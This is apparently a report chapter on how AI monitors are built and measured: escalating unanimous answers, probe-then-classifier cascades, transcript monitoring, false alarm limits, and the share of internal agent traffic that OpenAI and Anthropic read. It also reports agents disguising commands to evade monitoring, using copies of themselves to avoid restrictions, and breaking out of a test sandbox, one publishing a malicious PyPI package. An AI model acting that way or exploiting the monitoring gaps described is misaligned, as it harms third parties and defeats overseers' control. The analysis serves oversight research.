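### Escalating doubtful agreement

Wang and colleagues address this problem by sending doubtful cases to a person even when the models are unanimous. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers, to decide which cases are doubtful.

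1. Each model states a probability for every option, and the system averages the three.
2. On calibration questions with known answers, the system scores each question by 1 minus the average probability that the models gave to the correct option. A high score means that they thought the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold q. Here α is the share of questions on which the developer will tolerate losing the right answer.
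4. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, for example, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 10 per cent. If the models give A 85 per cent, B 12 and C 3, the set contains A and B, so the question goes to a person even though all three models may have chosen A.

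The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, even when the models' stated probabilities are inaccurate. However, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so sets with only one option can be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

After the last round, this method flagged 81.9 per cent of the 586 unanimous answers that were wrong, but also 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 that were correct. People would have to review about 1,575 answers to find 480 wrong ones, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain about 230. About 4 per cent of the unflagged answers were wrong, compared with about 15 per cent of all the unanimous answers.

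Results differed widely between subjects. In law, the method flagged 97.5 per cent of wrong consensuses and 95.9 per cent of correct ones, which is close to sending everything to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 per cent of wrong consensuses, because the models were so confident in their wrong answers that no alternative survived.

All of the improvement comes from escalating cases. The models reason no better than before, and simpler rules work about as well.

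| Rule for escalating | Wrong consensuses flagged (%) | Correct consensuses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has several options | 81.9 | 31.9 |
| Top probability below 95% | 79.4 | 26.8 |
| Top probability below a tuned threshold | 79.7 | 33.5 |
| Spread of probabilities above a tuned threshold | 80.0 | 35.1 |

A fixed 95 per cent threshold needs no calibration and sends fewer correct answers to people. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the short list of options it gives the reviewer.

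To save tokens, a developer may also want to stop the discussion in the first round that leaves a single option. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because it applies only to a round chosen in advance. If each of four rounds could lose the right answer on a different 5 per cent of questions, a system that stops this way could lose it on up to 20 per cent. Setting α to 1.25 per cent in each round would restore the 95 per cent guarantee, but would probably leave large sets of options. When Wang and colleagues tried α = 0.01, the final sets contained on average between seven and nine of the ten options in seven of the eight subjects.

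Discussion contributes to this problem because the models become more confident as it continues, even on questions they get wrong. On those questions, the right answer's probability falls towards zero, so the threshold has to be very loose to keep the right answer. More rounds can therefore make the remaining wrong consensuses harder to separate from the right ones.

### Sequential tests

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, was designed for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies it to discussion. After each round, a judge model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the positions agree. From earlier discussions, the developer estimates how scores are distributed when the group has usefully converged (f₁) and when it hasn't (f₀). The test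 adds up

log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

over the rounds. It stops and accepts the answer when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), and stops and reports a lack of consensus when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)). The two error limits are α, the chance of accepting a discussion that hasn't converged, and β, the chance of giving up on one that has.

With both limits at 5 per cent, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71, so the discussion stops at once. A score of 0.65 adds only about 1.5, so stopping takes two such rounds. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which crosses the lower boundary, so the result is no consensus.

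The error limits hold only if the two distributions are right, each round's score is independent of earlier scores once we know whether the group has converged, and the test can run until it reaches a boundary. Real rounds break the independence condition because the models have read the previous round. In Morandi's simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores raised the error rates from under 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. A cap on the number of rounds weakens the limits further. A group can also converge on a wrong answer, so the limits apply to wrong answers only if the developer sorts the earlier discussions by whether their answers were right.

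Morandi did sort them that way in a test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Model calls per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one vote | 3 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 15 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 4.1 | 97.0 |
| MMLU, one vote | 3 | 94.4 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 15 | 93.8 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 32 | 94.2 |

On GSM8K the test nearly always stopped after one round, using almost three quarters fewer calls than a five-round discussion. On MMLU it ran to its cap of eight rounds on 99.5 per cent of questions. The judge's agreement score there averaged 0.95 when the group was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so it was no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Morandi reasonably counts this as a successful warning, because the calibration step reveals the problem before a developer relies on the score.

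None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and a single vote used the least compute on both benchmarks. The calibration is also fragile because it used only 40 questions per benchmark. At these accuracies, that sample would typically include two or three wrong answers on MMLU and perhaps none or one on GSM8K. An overseer with few known failures to learn from would also struggle to estimate what a wrong consensus looks like.

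### From exam questions to safety judgements

Most of this evidence concerns exam questions, where agreement is more informative than it is when the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose two models each err independently on 20 per cent of cases. If there are ten options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the models are wrong in 0.7 per cent of the cases where they agree. With two options, this rises to 5.9 per cent, because two wrong verdicts always match.

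Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that all models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calculated how often all 67 models it examined were wrong on the same question, which limits the accuracy of any vote or choice among them. On GPQA Diamond, this almost never happened when the models chose from a list, but it did when they wrote their own answers to the same questions. With a list, some model will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. Reviewing code or an agent's plan is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one from a list.

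Because harmful cases are rare, the share of unanimous "safe" verdicts that are correct can be misleading, just as accuracy can. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and three monitors unanimously call 30 of them safe, along with 9,000 harmless cases. Only 0.3 per cent of their unanimous "safe" verdicts are wrong, but the monitors miss at least 30 per cent of the harmful cases.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are the closest evidence about safety, and they suggest that shared errors are at least as common there. But they come from only 300 response pairs. People also disagree about such preferences, so some of the shared errors may be disagreements with the labels. No study here included a participant trying to create false agreement. Morandi points out that such a participant could make the sequential test stop quickly on a wrong answer. Dropping the rebuttals from judge-mediated debate also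 saves compute and carries less of this risk, because a critic still looks for faults before the judge decides.

The findings about compute use probably apply to other settings better than the accuracy figures do. Long exchanges among similar models use a lot of compute in any setting, and there is little reason to expect them to reveal a fault that every participant overlooks. An overseer can reasonably stop when separate monitors agree that an action is unsafe, since a mistake causes a false alarm that a person can reverse. When they agree that it is safe, a mistake lets the action through, so the developer needs to spot-check those verdicts as it would a single overseer's confident acceptances.

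## Whether cheap monitors can choose what expensive ones read

Checking every conversation with a capable model would be expensive for a company whose models handle millions of them a day. Many monitoring systems therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and escalates suspicious cases to an expensive one. This saves a lot of compute when harmful cases are rare, but any harmful case the cheap monitor misses gets no further review.

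### What a cascade costs and catches

Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and e the share of cases escalated. The average cost per case is

c₁ + e × c₂.

If the expensive check uses 100 times as much compute as the cheap one and runs on 5 per cent of cases, the average compute per case is 6 times that of the cheap check instead of 100 times.

Now let r₁ be the share of harmful cases that the cheap check escalates, and r₂ the share of those that the expensive check catches. The cascade catches

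r₁ × r₂

of all harmful cases. If r₁ is 90 per cent and r₂ is 95 per cent, it catches 85.5 per cent. A perfect expensive check would raise this only to 90 per cent, because it never reads the other tenth. Raising r₁ to 95 per cent would achieve slightly more (90.25 per cent) without any improvement to the expensive check.

The developer has to measure r₂ on harmful cases that the cheap check escalated. These are probably the more obvious ones, so r₂ is weak evidence of how the expensive check would do on the rest.

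False alarm rates also multiply. If the cheap check escalates 5 per cent of harmless cases and the expensive check flags 1 per cent of those, only 0.05 per cent of harmless cases cause a false alarm. A developer can therefore set the cheap check to escalate cases on weak evidence, which uses more compute but adds few interruptions for users.

### Why activation probes are cheap

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the developer pays only for the multiplying and adding. For a model with L layers and d activations per layer, this takes about

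2 × L × d

operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, which comes to about 377,000 operations. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Such a probe is harder to train than to run, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50 per cent for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can rate the paragraph as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd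 token doesn't trigger an alarm. The probe missed more attacks when either change was removed or when it read fewer layers.

### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built several monitors to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One used a single classifier to read each answer together with the user's request. It worked better than Anthropic's previous system but used 50% more compute.

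They then put a smaller model in front of a newer version of the classifier. The smaller model used about a third as much compute and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. This cascade therefore needs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the classifier on everything. The smaller model accounts for 77 per cent of that, which is why replacing it with a probe saved so much.

Anthropic tested the probe version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which processes real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05 per cent.

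People also tried to get past each monitor. The table counts a serious failure whenever one strategy produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Monitor | Compute (previous system = 100) | Traffic flagged | Serious failures | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Smaller model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
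| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The probe version had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. Even if the probe version were no better than the cascade with the smaller model, testers would have found at most one failure about half the time. The monitors also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed between rounds. The results are good evidence that an eightfold saving caused no large loss of protection, but weak evidence that protection improved. They also don't show what share of ordinary harmful requests the probe failed to escalate.

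For escalated exchanges, the final score combines the probe's score (55 per cent) with the classifier's (45 per cent). In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a similar combination let through fewer attacks than the probe alone, the classifier alone or two classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe added information that a second classifier did not. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for this comparison, which probably overstates how well the combination performs. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

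### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Anthropic's recorded exchanges were cut off at 20,000 tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Except where noted below, they were trained only on shorter prompts.

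| Per cent | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Probe with learned weights for tokens | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
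| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The averaging probe caught most short attack prompts but almost no long ones. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but every extra harmless token is then another chance for a false alarm. Scoring short stretches of text was the best compromise.

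Training on long prompts also worked. A probe with learned weights trained this way missed 1.3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. Language models can fail on long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55 per cent of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues rank monitors by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The ten-token probe's weighted error was 2.6 per cent, close to Flash's 2.0 per cent, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the probe missed nearly twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. In these attacks, a conversation becomes harmful over several messages.

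The researchers then combined the probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and leaves the rest to Flash. The share of attacks caught is then

a + m × r₂,

where a is the share that the probe flags directly, m the share that it escalates and r₂ the share of those that Flash catches. Attacks that the probe confidently clears are still lost. If the averaging probe did the choosing, Flash would probably never read most of the long attacks.

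The combination of the probe and Flash had its lowest error when Flash read about 8 per cent of prompts. Escalating more than that made the results worse, because Flash then overruled the probe in cases where the probe did better. The error estimates for most settings overlap, so the best share to escalate remains uncertain. A version costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash did slightly better than Flash alone. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

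### Predicting when the expensive model will help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that a probe's uncertainty is a poor guide to what to escalate, because the expensive model may do no better on those cases. They define the value of escalating a case as

v = P(expensive) − P(probe),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Escalation helps if v is positive and does harm if it is negative.

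Their monitors look for high-stakes conversations, meaning ones that could lead to unsafe outcomes. One example is a radiology report on a wrist, for which the correct label is low-stakes. The probe gave a 5 per cent chance of high stakes, while the expensive model was almost certain the stakes were high, so v was −0.95. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently labelled this low-stakes and the expensive model corrected it, so v was close to +1.

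A rule that escalated the most uncertain fifth of cases would have sent the radiology report to the expensive model and kept the question about the car. (It measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the probe's median score.)

A monitor can't calculate v in deployment, where the correct answer is unknown. Pona and colleagues train a second small probe on labelled examples to predict v from the same activations, and escalate a case when the prediction passes a threshold. With Gemma 3 27B as the expensive model and a budget of 35 per cent of cases, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they escalated the most uncertain cases. The method also stopped adding calls once they brought no further gain on held-out data. Even when the expensive model was worse than the first probe on average, the method found some cases where the expensive model helped.

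The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee that escalations will stay within budget in the long run. The developer tries candidate thresholds on a calibration sample, starting with the strictest, and keeps those for which a statistical test rules out exceeding the budget. With a budget of 5 per cent of cases and 90 per cent confidence, a threshold passes only if it escalates at most one case in a sample of 100, or about 40 in a sample of 1,000. Small samples therefore leave much of the budget unused.

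The developer can instead guarantee a level of accuracy and minimise the number of expensive calls. Some accuracy targets can't be met, in which case the method returns no threshold.

Both guarantees assume that future cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. The budget guarantee covers the long-run average, so spending can still exceed the plan on a busy day. The accuracy guarantee works with different error measures, but ordinary accuracy is a poor choice when harmful cases are rare. (In the test sets, half of the cases were high-stakes.) A developer could apply the same procedure to the miss rate, but would need a large sample of labelled harmful cases.

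### Rereading a growing transcript

The cost formula treats each case as something the expensive check reads once. With an agent, a monitor may have to decide after every message whether to let the work continue. If it rereads the whole transcript each time, and the transcript has N messages of ℓ tokens each, it reads

ℓ × N(N + 1)/2

tokens in total. One transcript that Pramod and colleagues use as an example has 72 messages. At 200 tokens each, reading every message once takes 14,400 tokens, while rereading the transcript after each message takes 525,600. Doubling the transcript's length roughly quadruples that cost. A monitor can save tokens by running only after the agent's own messages.

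Pramod and colleagues tested how much the extra reading helps. Their benchmark covers decomposition attacks and prompt injection, in which the agent follows a malicious instruction contained in a document or tool result. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts that Gemma 4 26B caught while falsely flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition caught | Injection caught |
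|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Whole transcript | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Whole transcript | The overall intention | 95.6% | No usable threshold |

Reading the whole transcript clearly helped, but only if the monitor was asked the right question. When it was asked to judge the overall intention, it flagged at least 63 per cent of harmless injection transcripts at any threshold that flagged anything. Those transcripts contained the malicious instruction, as the harmful ones did, but the agent had ignored it. Changing the question fixed this without any extra reading.

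In another version, one model call selected relevant quotations and a second scored only those. This version caught 93.2 per cent of decomposition attacks and 99.5 per cent of injections. The first call still had to read the transcript, so this saves money only if a cheaper model makes that call.

The effect of a smaller monitor depended on the threat. The next table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3.5 when the monitor judged the latest action given the whole transcript, again with false alarms capped at 10 per cent.

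| Parameters | Decomposition caught | Injection caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 77.9% | 46.3% |
| 4 billion | 89.5% | 72.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.6% | 87.8% |
| 27 billion | 94.9% | 99.8% |

The model with 9 billion parameters scored only 2 points lower than the one with 27 billion on decomposition, but 12 points lower on injection. A developer who tested the smaller model only on decomposition would have thought it performed almost as well as the larger one.

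A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. On decomposition attacks, the best Gemma monitor raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the attack's completion in only half of the transcripts. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation. In a cascade, early alarms can use up calls to the expensive monitor before there is much for it to find.

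### When longer reasoning helps a monitor

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors did better when told to reason step by step. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one. On decomposition attacks, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens as it did without the instruction, and its AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036, depending on the prompt. Qwen3.6 27B wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its AUC fell by 0.004 to 0.024.

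A token limit can also break a monitor without an obvious sign. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used all its output tokens on reasoning before it produced a score. The software recorded the missing scores as the lowest possible suspicion, and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The failing monitor also used over three times as many tokens. Pramod and colleagues recommend counting the distinct scores a monitor produces, because that count fell from 303 to 10.

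OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports more favourable results. OpenAI had several models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and varied how much reasoning the monitors did. Reasoning models became better monitors with more effort, and larger, more capable models were generally better too. In a comparison using o4-mini, monitoring improved faster with effort when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

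In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of target cases it catches by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of target cases and leaves alone 95 per cent of the others scores 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25. The monitors usually raised few false alarms, so the score mostly reflects how many target cases they caught.

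The two sets of results may differ because the monitors saw different evidence. In Pramod and colleagues' reasoning test, the monitors read only the messages from users and tools, whereas OpenAI's could often read the agent's reasoning. Longer thought probably helps more when the text contains clues that a quick reading would miss. The model types and tasks also differed, so neither result settles how much effort an expensive monitor needs.

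A developer can also use compute to produce more evidence. OpenAI found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasoned more could nearly match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to monitor, but used more compute overall. Asking an agent follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies also helped in early tests. Follow-up questions suit a cascade well because the developer needs to use compute on them only in suspicious cases.

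### False alarm limits that fail on new cases

A developer usually sets a monitor's threshold on a sample of harmless cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether the resulting limit held on new harmless cases. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, had just read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would obey it. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless attempts.

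Gao used 100 calibration cases to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10 per cent. On 75 new cases, the probe raised false alarms in 14 (18.7 per cent), and a monitor that read the text raised them in 15 (20 per cent). If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of raising at least that many false alarms. The new cases involved different user tasks, which may be why both monitors exceeded the limit.

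A limit on false alarms can also fail if the developer sets it for each check of an agent instead of for the whole task. False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over repeated readings of code. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during a task is 40 per cent after ten independent checks and 64 per cent after twenty. A monitor that checks an agent after every action therefore needs a limit for the whole task.

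AUC does not reveal either problem. One of Gao's probes had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases. The test also covered only one small model and one kind of attack, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

Thresholds can also turn out too strict. Pramod and colleagues set theirs on 58 harmless decomposition transcripts, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. On the remaining transcripts, one Gemma monitor had a rate of 13 per cent. A Qwen3.6 monitor had a rate of 1.3 per cent, but it caught 54 per cent of attacks, when a better threshold would have caught 86 per cent and kept false alarms within the 10 per cent limit.

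Stricter limits need larger samples. To be 1 − δ confident that false alarms stay below α, Gao's method requires at least

ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. For 95 per cent confidence, that is 59 cases for a limit of 5 per cent, but nearly 6,000 for a limit of 0.05 per cent, the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged. Even a sample of that size doesn't help if later traffic is different.

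In a cascade, more false alarms from the cheap monitor give the expensive one more to read. If escalations double from 5 to 10 per cent in the example with costs of 1 and 100, the average cost rises from 6 to 11. A developer who can't afford that has to leave some escalated cases unread or raise the threshold, which lets more harmful cases through.

### Random checks on what the cheap monitor cleared

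More false alarms from the cheap monitor raise the compute bill, but more misses can make misuse appear to have fallen. Suppose a million cases a month include 1,000 harmful ones. The cheap monitor escalates 50,000 cases, including 900 of the harmful ones, and the expensive monitor catches 855 of those. Then people start using the system differently, and the cheap monitor escalates only 500 of the harmful cases, of which the expensive monitor catches 475. Detections fall by almost half, and the developer may conclude that misuse has fallen, although there are still 1,000 harmful cases a month.

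To find the mistake, the developer also needs to run the expensive check on a random sample of the cases that the cheap check cleared, because the missing cases are not among those it escalated. A 1 per cent sample would be about 9,500 cases and would increase the number of expensive calls by 19 per cent. It would contain about one harmful case before the change and five after it. If the cheap check had not changed, the sample would contain five or more harmful cases only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

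People would still have to review what the expensive check flags. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag nine or ten harmless cases in the sample, more than the number of harmful ones.

The developer can make the audit more efficient by sampling more heavily from cases that almost reached the threshold, as long as every case has some chance of selection. Each harmful case found must then be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one from a group sampled at 1 per cent represents about 100 harmful cases, and one from a group sampled at 10 per cent represents about ten.

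The expensive check may also miss some of the same cases as the cheap one. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their probes on labels from a larger classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. People should therefore review some of the random sample directly, including cases that the expensive check labels harmless. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so whenever that model changes, the developer should also retrain the probe and temporarily audit a larger share of cases.

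## What AI companies monitor and what they leave unread

Most public information about how AI companies monitor their own models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of both companies use AI agents for coding and research, and monitors read records of that work for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it reads nearly all of its internal coding traffic. Anthropic reads some kinds of traffic in full and samples others, in one case at about one in 5,000.

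### OpenAI's near-complete coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models. The monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

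This figure is compatible with Auto-review's 7.2 per cent coverage of Codex actions because the two monitors work at different times. Unlike Auto-review, this monitor reads the record after the actions have been taken, so it can read almost everything and still be too late to prevent harm.

The unread 0.1 per cent came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and it may contain more than its share of the bad cases. If it contains one bad case in ten, the monitor reads only 90 per cent of them.

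OpenAI also reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and employees notice only the 20 most blatant cases. A monitor could catch all 20 and still miss most of the other 80.

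Outside researchers tested OpenAI's system more directly that summer. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks at the company. They could read its code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. Because OpenAI was still expanding the system, the researchers didn't establish how much the new version covers.

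### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of Claude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates below. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent, and a completion is what the model writes in response to one prompt.

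| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | 100% |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
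| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The only monitor that covers all the traffic receives the agent's output but not the prompt. A second monitor receives both, and roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach it at some point. Further filtering removes false alarms and leaves researchers about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) to read each week.

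According to ai.rud.is, the report acknowledges that monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This secrecy has some value, because an agent that knew which traffic was rarely read could move its misbehaviour there. The second monitor would read an action 25 per cent of the time if it were a coding tool call, but 125 times less often if it were other tool-use traffic. Random sampling therefore gives much less protection if the agent can choose the category.

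### What a sample can find

Suppose a monitor reads a random share q of transcripts and recognises a bad one with probability r. If there are n bad transcripts, the chance that it detects none of them is

(1 − qr)^n.

With r at 80 per cent, this gives:

| Share read | Chance of detecting one bad transcript | Bad transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2 |
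| 25% | 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 4% | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | about 1,870 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | about 18,700 |

At low sampling rates, improving the monitor helps much less than reading more transcripts. With 0.2 per cent of transcripts sampled, a perfect monitor would reduce the number of bad transcripts needed from 1,870 to about 1,500. Doubling the share read to 0.4 per cent without changing the monitor would reduce it to about 935.

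Sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal frequent misbehaviour than a single act. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 transcripts and produces a million transcripts, a 0.2 per cent sample has about an 80 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If the model commits only one serious act of sabotage, the chance of finding it is 0.16 per cent. Relying on sampling is acceptable only where the stakes are low in Christiano's sense.

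The formula can underestimate the chance of detecting harm in long tasks. Anthropic appears to sample completions and tool calls, and one task may contain thousands of them. If a task has 500 harmful steps and a monitor would recognise each one with 80 per cent probability, sampling 0.2 per cent of steps gives about a 55 per cent chance of detecting the task. But many harmful steps look innocent on their own, particularly to a monitor that can't see the prompt.

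It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If the fifth of bad transcripts that the monitor misses all involve one kind of misbehaviour, the same monitor won't detect that kind however many transcripts it reads.

### The incidents that nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

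The runs were hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

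Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the incidents either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites this delay as evidence against the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models.

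In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says its earlier work on monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic doesn't explain there why it sampled, so attributing the choice to the cost of compute would be a guess.

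Six bad runs are too few for a small sample to catch reliably. A monitor that recognises 80 per cent of bad runs would have to read about half of all runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the six. If it read only 1 per cent, the chance would be about 5 per cent. One detection would probably have been enough, though, since a single suspicious run could have prompted the same wider search.

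Even that search missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. According to an alignment assessment Anthropic published in September, it found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out the break-in in January, about seven months before it was detected.

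Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence about unauthorised internet access but weaker evidence about other misbehaviour, because the first scan would have discarded any transcript without signs of internet access.

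A longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation of the attacks. In July it attributed them mainly to the faulty setup and to Claude's belief that everything was simulated. By September it had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts with edited evidence. Stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and that the wish to publish quickly had limited its first analysis.

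### Reading more, and reading in time

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents if they had been running. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that check agents' actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read the chain of thought after the event also caught two, but missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Reading every transcript would therefore not have been enough to catch that attack.

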